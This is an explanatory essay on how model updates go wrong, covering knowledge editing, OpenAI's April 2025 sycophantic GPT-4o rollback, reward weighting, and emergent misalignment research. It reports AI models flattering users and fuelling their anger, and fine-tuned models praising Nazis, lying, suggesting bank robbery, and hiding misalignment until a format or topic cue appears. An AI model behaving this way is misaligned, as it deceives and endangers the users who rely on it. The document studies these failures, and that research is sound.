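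SDFT takes about four times as long as fine-tuning. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its input, and on a model with 3 billion weights it did worse than fine-tuning. Student models sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", although they had been given no text to refer to. The evidence on SDFT is mixed for models that reason at length before answering. It raised one such model's medical score from 31.2 to 43.7, but *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines ways self-distillation fails for them.

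### Training only a few memory slots

In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reduced forgetting by limiting which weights could change. They replaced one feed-forward component in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a memory of a million slots. The model reads only about a hundred of these slots for each token.

For each batch of new text, a program scores every slot by multiplying two numbers. The first is the slot's share of all reads in the batch. The second is log((N + 1)/(n + 1)), where N is the number of batches in a sample of general web text and n is the number of those in which the model reads the slot. The main experiments used N = 1,000. A slot read in all 1,000 batches scores zero, because log(1) is zero, so training doesn't change it. For a slot read in only nine, the second number is 4.6. Training changes only the highest-scoring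 slots, 500 in the main test.

In that test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of paraphrases. The researchers then measured how well it still answered questions from a separate set, Natural Questions. For the same amount of new learning, its score fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning.

The optimiser, the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes, explains part of the gap. Lin and colleagues used a simpler optimiser for their own method than for the others. When the other methods used it too, they forgot less but also learned less, and sparse memory still forgot least. Sparse memory also requires a model with a memory layer, which most deployed models lack. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to pretrained models and again reports little forgetting.

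As with direct edits, training the model on the refund rule alone may not change its decision on day 20, because the model may use different slots to answer that question.

### Watching for drift

Developers can also watch for damage during training. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models, each with about a billion weights and small enough to run on a laptop, on central-bank statements, then science questions, then arithmetic. Each model had 500 examples per task and kept a single LoRA adapter throughout. At every checkpoint they tested the model on all three tasks and measured its KL divergence from the original model on a fixed set of other prompts.

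The results depended heavily on the model. Gemma's average accuracy fell from 52% after the first task to 32% after the third, while its divergence rose from 3.0 to 8.0. Qwen finished at 59%, with a divergence of 3.3. Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at arithmetic, and it caused the largest rise in divergence whether it came first or last.

Divergence was only a rough guide to accuracy. Across all 18 checkpoints the correlation was −0.68, but it was −0.85 in the original task order and a statistically insignificant −0.29 in the reverse order. Qwen's divergence rose almost ninefold after the arithmetic training, yet its average accuracy fell by only two points. The measure covers only the first token of each response, so it could rise because a model started opening its responses with a bare number, even if the model had lost no knowledge. A developer could sensibly treat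 a jump in divergence as a reason to run more tests, but not use divergence alone as a release check. The same monitoring would suit products that update every night, where a decline can build up over many small steps.

### Long runs of direct edits

After n direct edits, a table of weights W becomes W + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ. The first edit is exact at first, but each later edit shifts its output slightly. If each of 1,000 edits moves an unrelated output by 1% in a random direction, the shifts partly cancel and typically total about 32%. If they all push the same way, they total ten times the original output. Later edits also start from a damaged model, so the keys and target values computed from it become less reliable.

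*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) distinguishes two results of this build-up. A model can lose earlier edits, or it can collapse, losing general abilities such as producing sensible text. Collapse is worse because further edits can't work on a model that can no longer interpret the question. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces collapse to repeated edits gradually disrupting the directions that a table of weights amplifies most. A model's general abilities depend heavily on these directions.

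Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that the usual tests had overstated how well editing works, even for single edits. They collected 19,249 ordinary questions and used six editing methods to correct the ones that a model had answered wrongly. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier papers. The table shows how the score of a refined version of ROME on Llama 3 fell as they made the test more realistic, one step at a time.

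| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Usual test, with the same prompt for editing and testing | 98.5% |
| Instructions added before the question | 93.0% |
| Model continues from its own words | 85.1% |
| Another model judges whether the whole answer is right | 78.3% |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6% |

The third row removes teacher forcing. For the answer "14 days", a test with teacher forcing supplies "14" and checks whether "days" comes next, even if the model would have begun with "30". The last row removes a limit that cuts off the model's output at the length of the right answer. One edited model correctly gave the date of April Fools' Day as "April 1st", then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

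The 38.5% average also includes two methods that did especially badly, and the other four averaged 52%. A better way of ending answers might recover some of the losses in the last row. The realistic test is still the relevant one for the airline, because its customers read whole answers.

### GRACE and WISE

The two weakest methods in that comparison, GRACE and WISE, were designed for long sequences of edits. Both keep the original weights and store corrections separately. GRACE saves the hidden state for an edited question together with a replacement value. If a later question's hidden state is within a set distance of a saved one, GRACE substitutes the replacement value. Otherwise, the model runs as before. WISE edits a copy of one feed-forward component and uses a routing rule to choose between the copy and the original for each question.

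Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row to Llama 3, one at a time, and then applied the realistic test:

| Method | Edited questions right | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of selected weights | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE | 7.2% | 10.4% |

GRACE preserved everything because it hardly ever changed an answer. In the single-edit tests, adding instructions before the question lowered its score from 99.8% to 41.2%, and to 3.6% when the model also had to continue from its own output. The added instructions presumably moved the hidden state out of range of the saved one. A larger range would match more paraphrases but also more unrelated questions.

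Yang and colleagues also tracked MEMIT through five batches of 20 edits. The first batch initially worked well but lost much of its effect as later batches arrived. MEMIT did best with all the edits in one batch, so an airline that used it would do better to collect corrections and apply them together. Even with a single batch, MEMIT got less than 30% of 1,000 edits right.

### What newer editing methods reach

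Methods from 2026 hold up over many more edits, at least in their developers' own tests. In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) edit a sparse set of components that they identify as carrying a fact. They report that models kept their scores in general knowledge and school maths after 3,000 edits in a row, while models edited with other methods got worse. Zhang and colleagues' method, REVIVE, blocks changes to the directions that a model's weights amplify most. It can be added to existing editing methods, and it improved their results on both the edits and general abilities in runs of up to 20,000 edits.

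*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that errors need not accumulate. With a technique called lifelong normalization, early edits made later ones more successful. Successive changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions and stayed limited in size, which reduced interference between edits and drift from the original model.

However, results depend heavily on the test. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) studies edits that share a subject, where models have to follow instructions using the new facts. RoSE, the method it proposes, did better than AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE in short sequences, but its overall score on Llama 3.1 fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after only 40. The airline's corrections would resemble this test more than a list of unrelated facts, since most would concern the same few policies.

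### Retention and consistency

Retention means that a model keeps its earlier answers and skills, while consistency means that its answers agree with one another. A model can have full retention without consistency. For example, an assistant might learn to state a 14-day refund window but still grant refunds on day 20, as it did before. It would pass a retention test that includes the day-20 decision, even though that decision contradicts the window it now states.

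Hardly any of these experiments test for contradictions:

| Experiment | What it tests after an update | Tests for contradictions? |
|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, reinforcement learning | New task, unrelated benchmarks | No |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, self-distillation | New skills and facts, indirect questions, unrelated benchmarks | Partly |
| Lin and colleagues | New facts, unrelated benchmarks | No |
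| Paula and colleagues | Three tasks, drift on other prompts | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Edited facts, paraphrases, unrelated facts | No |

The indirect questions about natural disasters come closest to testing consistency, because a model that knows about an earthquake but omits the country from a list of those needing aid has given inconsistent answers. But the original model had no beliefs about these events, so the test can't show whether an old answer remains alongside a new one. Yang and colleagues deliberately left out questions that require reasoning from an edited fact.

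Smith (2026), in *Interview with Minji Park*, reports a test of whether old values return, though it concerns an assistant's stored notes rather than its weights. Park and her colleagues used 44 conversations in which a user replaced one value with another. At first, deleting the old value from the prompt gave answers as accurate as retracting it from the stored notes. On the next turn, the old value came back in 31 conversations after deletion and in none after retraction, a difference that a test run immediately after the correction would have missed.

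Separate accuracy scores can't show how often a model contradicts itself. Suppose the airline asks about the refund window and about a refund on day 20 in 100 different wordings, and the assistant gets each question right 90 times. If it gets both wrong in the same ten cases, it is applying the old rule to both questions in those cases and never contradicts itself. If the two errors never fall in the same case, it contradicts itself in 20 of the 100. To tell which is happening, the airline has to score the two answers as a pair and repeat the test after every update.

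## The ChatGPT update of April 2025, which combined several reward signals

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of update at a time, but companies often combine several changes in one release. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it started withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

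### What OpenAI changed

For an update of this kind, OpenAI tests many small adjustments to training separately, then combines them into a single model and evaluates it before release. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

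One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't say what the primary signal measured or how much weight each signal had. It also didn't report retraining the model without the ratings, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

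OpenAI may have already used the ratings in some form to train earlier models. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the incident, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of teaching its models. It attributes the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

### Why the release checks didn't stop it

OpenAI tested the merged model as well as the separate changes, using four kinds of check:

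| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions, covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
| Trials by expert staff, who talk to the model | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off | OpenAI hadn't told testers to look for sycophancy, and it gave the other results more weight |
| Safety tests | OpenAI reported no separate result | They looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users |
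| A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users | Users seemed to like it | The measures said too little about sycophancy |

OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should get better ratings whether or not its answers have improved, so that measure was a poor check on the new signal.

The expert trials, which didn't depend on ratings, produced the only warning. Some testers had a vague sense that something was wrong, and OpenAI had to decide whether that was enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update and later called that decision wrong. The software developer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's report, considers this the company's biggest mistake. But OpenAI didn't say how often testers have similar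 doubts about updates that turn out well, so it's hard to judge how seriously it should have taken these doubts before the release.

### The rollback and what OpenAI did next

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the old weights presumably also removed the useful parts of the update, since the developers had merged all the changes into one model.

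OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in behaviour, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release. It said it would block releases on qualitative evidence even when measures such as A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give expert trials more weight, to consider letting volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes.

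OpenAI has since done some of this publicly. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as another reward signal in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. This test resembles the training reward, so it is weak evidence by itself. But in early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were also 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI made these measurements itself and called them preliminary.

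In May 2025, OpenAI said that its research on users' emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its release checks. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%. OpenAI also created new tests for emotional reliance for that release.

OpenAI has also announced at least one subtle change. In the thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy* on its forum, a user copied a notice that GPT-5 would become warmer and that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. The user complained that "Great question!" was appearing in responses where it hadn't before. Outsiders will find it harder to check whether OpenAI now lets testers' doubts block a release.

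### How a small change in weights can reverse a preference

The usual way to combine reward signals is a weighted sum:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

Each R on the right is the score from one signal, and each w is its weight. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.7 on the primary reward and 0.4 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If the weights add up to 1, the totals are:

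| Weight on ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| One third | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once ratings have more than one third of the weight, even though the answers and people's opinions of them are unchanged.

Two changes can also pass their tests separately but fail together. Suppose one team adds ratings with a weight of 20%. Another team adds a score for whether the user keeps chatting, also with a weight of 20%, which happens to give the two answers the same scores as the ratings do. The honest answer wins when each change is tested alone. When both are merged, the primary reward has only 60% of the weight, and the flattering answer wins. OpenAI's changes to memory and data weren't necessarily reward signals, so the April update may have worked differently.

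Training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of reinforcement learning that penalises divergence from the old model. This version multiplies the old probability of each answer by e^(tR), where R is the answer's score and t measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

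With 40% of the weight on ratings, the flattering answer leads by 0.04. If the old model chose each answer half the time, the new one flatters 60% of the time when t = 10 and 98% when t = 100. The effect is smaller if the old model was already confident. For example, if the old model flattered 1% of the time, the new one would do so only 1.5% of the time at t = 10.

Shapira and colleagues proved that, when training optimises only weakly for reward, sycophancy rises if answers that agree with a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. When training optimises more strongly, a few very high-scoring answers that agree with the false belief can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

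They trace the gaps to bias in the people whose preferences train the reward. They propose penalizing agreement just enough to keep training from making the model more sycophantic. The penalty won't remove sycophancy the model already had, and developers can apply it only if they can tell when a user's belief is false.

### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Researchers at Meta ran a similar experiment in which the weight on each reward is known. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. Only about 0.1% of answers received one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set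 of prompts, so the method didn't add up three scores for every answer.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The tone became more positive and "bubbly". Too much training on hearts could also lead a model to end its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract more of them. Han and colleagues say in their introduction that the method maintained helpfulness and safety, but the scores they report for both fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

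The signal closely predicted what users would do. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of heart reactions. But it also penalised proper refusals, because people seldom respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias. An airline that trained on hearts would have the same problem with correct refusals on day 20.

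### Feedback as evidence about one reward

A weighted sum treats each score as part of the goal. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, instead treat each piece of feedback as evidence about a single underlying reward, r, which nobody observes directly. They developed the theory for robots, but it applies to any feedback that a developer can describe as a choice between options:

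P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

- c is the option a person chose, and the sum covers every option c′ they could have chosen.
- ψ(c) is the behaviour that the option stands for.
- β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero, the choice is random.

Working out which options a person was choosing between is the difficult part. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen a robot that stands still over one that carries on. A thumbs-down usually means that the person is comparing the behaviour with what they expected, as earlier studies of reward and punishment found. On this reading, a customer who gives a thumbs-down after being refused a refund on day 20 prefers the refund they expected.

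Jeon and colleagues combine feedback by multiplying the probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. Suppose a developer starts with even odds on whether the honest answer is worth one unit more than the flattering answer or one unit less. If an expert with β = 3 prefers the honest answer, the odds become about 20 to 1 in its favour. Each user has β = 0.5, so a user who prefers the flattering answer divides those odds by only about 1.6. But six such users cancel out the expert, and 20 make the odds about 1,100 to 1 in favour of flattery.

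Like the forecasters' formula, the multiplication assumes independent errors, but 20 users who all enjoy praise make correlated errors. Giving each vote a low β doesn't solve this for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

The idea of one underlying reward also fails when people want different things, or when one of them has the authority to decide. The airline's refund rule, for example, isn't evidence of what customers want. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that most systems serve several groups and that it is an open question how to combine their preferences ethically. They also warn that a system with a wrong model of human behaviour could infer a worse reward than a designer would write by hand.

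### What happens when ratings omit their context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what a reward model learns when raters disagree because of "hidden context", meaning reasons the data don't record, such as the rater's income, the instructions they followed, or whether they cared more about accuracy or kindness.

Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80 out of 100 students lose one unit each from seeing this information and the other 20 gain ten units each, including it gives a net benefit of 120 units. But 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that omit it.

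The standard training method gives each answer one score and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with hidden context, this method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the alternatives. The ranking therefore depends largely on how many people prefer an answer, rather than how much it matters to them. The rule can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

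The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the April update, time may have been part of the hidden context. A thumbs-up records how someone feels when they read an answer, and OpenAI admitted in its first statement that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

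Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed for a reason the data leave out. They tested it on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers:

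| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the bottom 1% point | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the low end of its predicted range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike. Predicting a range didn't help by itself. The method depends on raters disagreeing, so if nearly everyone enjoys flattery, the range for a flattering answer will be narrow and the method won't penalise it.

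### Methods that keep the signals apart

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 keep reward signals separate for longer during training. *GDPO* (2026) addresses a fault in how GRPO compares total scores within a group of answers. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail tests and one of two answers fails both. The totals are 0 and 1 if the other answer passes one test, and 0 and 2 if it passes both. GRPO rescales either pair to −1 and +1, so training rewards the better answer equally in both cases. GDPO rescales the scores on each test separately before adding them, so passing both tests counts twice as much as passing one. It did better than GRPO in all the reported experiments.

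Separate rescaling also prevents a signal from dominating just because its numbers are larger. In *Two is better than one* (2026), researchers combined a score between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's certainty on a different scale. When they added the two before rescaling, the certainty measure had roughly ten times as much influence on training, and the other score had almost none.

Rescaling doesn't determine the right weights. In the business plan example, the two answers differ by 0.2 on the primary reward and by 0.4 on ratings. Rescaling makes these gaps equal, so the flattering answer now wins only if ratings get more than half the weight, instead of more than a third. That would help here, but only because the gap was larger on ratings. If the gap had been larger on the primary reward, rescaling would have made it easier for the flattering answer to win.

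When signals measure nearly the same thing, a weighted sum counts what they share more than once. Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried to remove the overlap before adding the signals, with mixed results. Their method can give a signal a negative weight, so that training works against it. If two signals have a correlation of 0.8, for example, this happens to the one with the smaller starting weight whenever that weight is less than half the other's. In an experiment on maths with two nearly identical rewards, the method drove down the one with the smaller starting weight.

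Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, assign each reward to the words it concerns. They compare the model's predictions with and without the information that a test checks, and give more of the reward to the words whose probabilities change most. For the airline's assistant, a test of whether it states the right refund window would mostly affect the number of days, and a test of politeness would mostly affect the wording around it. With this method, training was faster and gave better results on database queries, detailed instructions and the use of software tools. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) combines models instead of adding rewards together.

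*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) rescales each reward for an image generator separately, uses rules to make the rewards depend on the prompt, and adds a veto to prevent reward hacking. A veto suits the airline's refund rule better than a weight, because no number of thumbs-up ratings can outweigh a veto. It would also have worked in the business-plan example if the developer had rejected every answer that scored below 0.6 on the primary reward. But a veto requires a test for the fault, and OpenAI's release checks did not include one for sycophancy in April 2025.

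## Training meant for one setting that changed behaviour in others

The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 combined several changes, but a single reward can also alter behaviour in settings where the developer never applied it. In a much less serious case, OpenAI's models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the habit to a reward for one optional personality in ChatGPT.

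### How the goblins spread

OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since that model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A few months later GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and this time OpenAI noticed that they were especially common in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt to make the model act as a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, averaging about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

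The prompt explained some of this. But OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to teach its models the Nerdy personality, with a reward signal for that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs from the same task without those words.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as mentions with the prompt increased during training, mentions without it increased by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt doubled from 1% to 2%, the rate without it might have doubled from 0.01% to 0.02%.

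If training changed something that both settings share, the word's rate should rise by the same proportion in each. A language model gives each possible next word a score, s, and makes the word's probability proportional to eˢ. If training adds d to the score of "goblin" in every setting, the word's probability rises by a factor of about eᵈ in each, as long as the word stays rare. A change tied to the Nerdy prompt would have raised only the Nerdy rate.

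The habit could also pass from one model to the next, because OpenAI reuses some model outputs as training data:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. Training makes goblins more common in the model's outputs.
3. Some of those outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
4. A model trained on the examples mentions goblins more readily, with or without the original reward.

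OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and gremlins less often. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause of the mentions, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI added an instruction against creature words to the standing prompt of Codex, its coding product. It also removed the reward and filtered those words out of its training data. Such a filter can miss parts of the habit or remove legitimate uses. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the habit too, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

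The account mixes measurements with inferences:

| Link | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| From reward to outputs | The Nerdy reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of audited datasets | The reward made the words more common |
| From Nerdy to other settings | Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt | The habit transferred from Nerdy training |
| From outputs to training data | GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many creature words | Reused outputs had brought them in |
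| From training data to GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 | The data caused or reinforced the habit |

The inference about the reward is well supported, since two-thirds of the mentions came from the small part of ChatGPT that the reward was meant for. The later inferences are plausible but less well supported. OpenAI says only that its evidence "suggests" transfer, and it doesn't report training a model without the reward, or without the creature examples, to see whether the habit disappeared.

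### Insecure code and wider misbehaviour

Laboratory experiments have produced the same kind of spread with much worse behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 6,000 requests for help with Python, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

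Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the requests from the harmful dataset with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. The second result is especially informative because only the requests differed from the harmful dataset. They suggested that the new requests gave the assistant an innocent reason for writing bad code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe both control datasets and test them again in *Conditional misalignment*.

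How often a model gives harmful answers depends on the model, the data and the wording of the question. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In a later experiment by Turner and colleagues, a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of them were coherent.

Other models seem safe until a question resembles their training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them questions such as how to make a quick buck. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. Telling the model to write its answer as a Python string raised the rate to 25.0%. GPT-4.1's rate was at most 2.1% without this instruction and 43.3% with it.

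The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. Developers who tested only road-trip questions before release would have missed the problem.

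Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that insecure code was only one of many possible causes of broad misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. OpenAI's shorter account of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), describes a model trained on bad car advice that first suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to get money.

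Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, when a grader rewarded incorrect responses. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the reward could hardly have taught the model a villainous character from scratch. Wang and colleagues suggest that training drew on a character the model could already represent.

### The persona feature

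To look for such a character, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's hidden state down into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, and researchers can often tell what it represents from the texts that activate it most. The search went as follows:

1. They trained the autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of GPT-4o, which gave them 2.1 million features.
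2. They ran GPT-4o on a set of test questions before and after training it on wrong answers, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had increased.
3. They added each feature's direction, d, to the hidden state, h, so that it became h + αd, and measured how the answers changed. A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative α weakens it.
4. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly and examined the texts that activated them.

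The most powerful of the ten features responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features had to do with sarcasm.

Because the researchers changed the feature directly, this is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be. But the toxic persona feature doesn't control all bad behaviour. Strengthening it led to more illegal suggestions without making the model less accurate, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features caused factual errors. Weakening the toxic persona feature almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but it worked less well on the one trained on bad legal advice.

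Wang and colleagues argue that the behaviour spreads because a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, including malicious ones. Training on insecure code strengthens a malicious character, since this makes such code more likely and lowers the training error, but the same character also recommends robbing banks.

Bayes' rule suggests roughly why so little evidence could be enough. Suppose the model answers as one of two characters. One is a careful assistant, with a starting probability of 99.9%, who writes unrequested insecure code in 1 of every 1,000 answers. The other is malicious and does so half the time. One such answer raises the probability of the malicious character from 0.1% to 33%, and a second raises it to 99.6%. If the user asked for insecure code, though, both characters would write it, so the answers would be no evidence about which one was speaking,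 which matches the result of the second control. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, and a real model can represent far more than two characters.

The feature may also give early warning of misalignment. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Broad misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. However, Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and they compared the model before and after a short training run. They acknowledge that finding an unknown fault after longer and more varied training would be harder.

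### Reversing the effect

A model that has become misaligned this way can recover quickly. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 insecure answers and trained it on secure code. After 120 examples, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well and left a score of 0.5%.

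The original fault was harder to remove than its side effects. After longer training, the model corrected with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

Dubiński and colleagues also found that standard tests can miss misalignment that remains after retraining. They trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, and it then behaved well on the standard questions. When they asked for answers as Python strings, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still rare at 0.41%.

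### Training on good conduct

If training a model on bad car advice can make it suggest crimes, training it on good health advice might make it more honest in other areas. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. They then used a language model to write conversations that tested each trait in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a director wanted brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and a good answer had to avoid updating the whole fleet at once.

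They then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. The baseline used only OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data. For the second model, they replaced 5% of that data with the new conversations and rewarded beneficial behaviour in them. On other conversations of the same kind, the second model scored 0.607 on average and the baseline scored 0.406.

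The more interesting results come from 53 tests that other researchers had designed independently, covering deception, cheating on code, health advice and more. In a further experiment, the 5% came only from conversations about health, while the tests covered other subjects.

| Training data and tests | Number of tests | Better than baseline | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, all tests | 53 | 44 | 9.1 points |
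| All fields, tests based on real user traffic | 16 | 14 | 3.6 points |
| Health only, tests on other subjects | 19 | 17 | 11.3 points |

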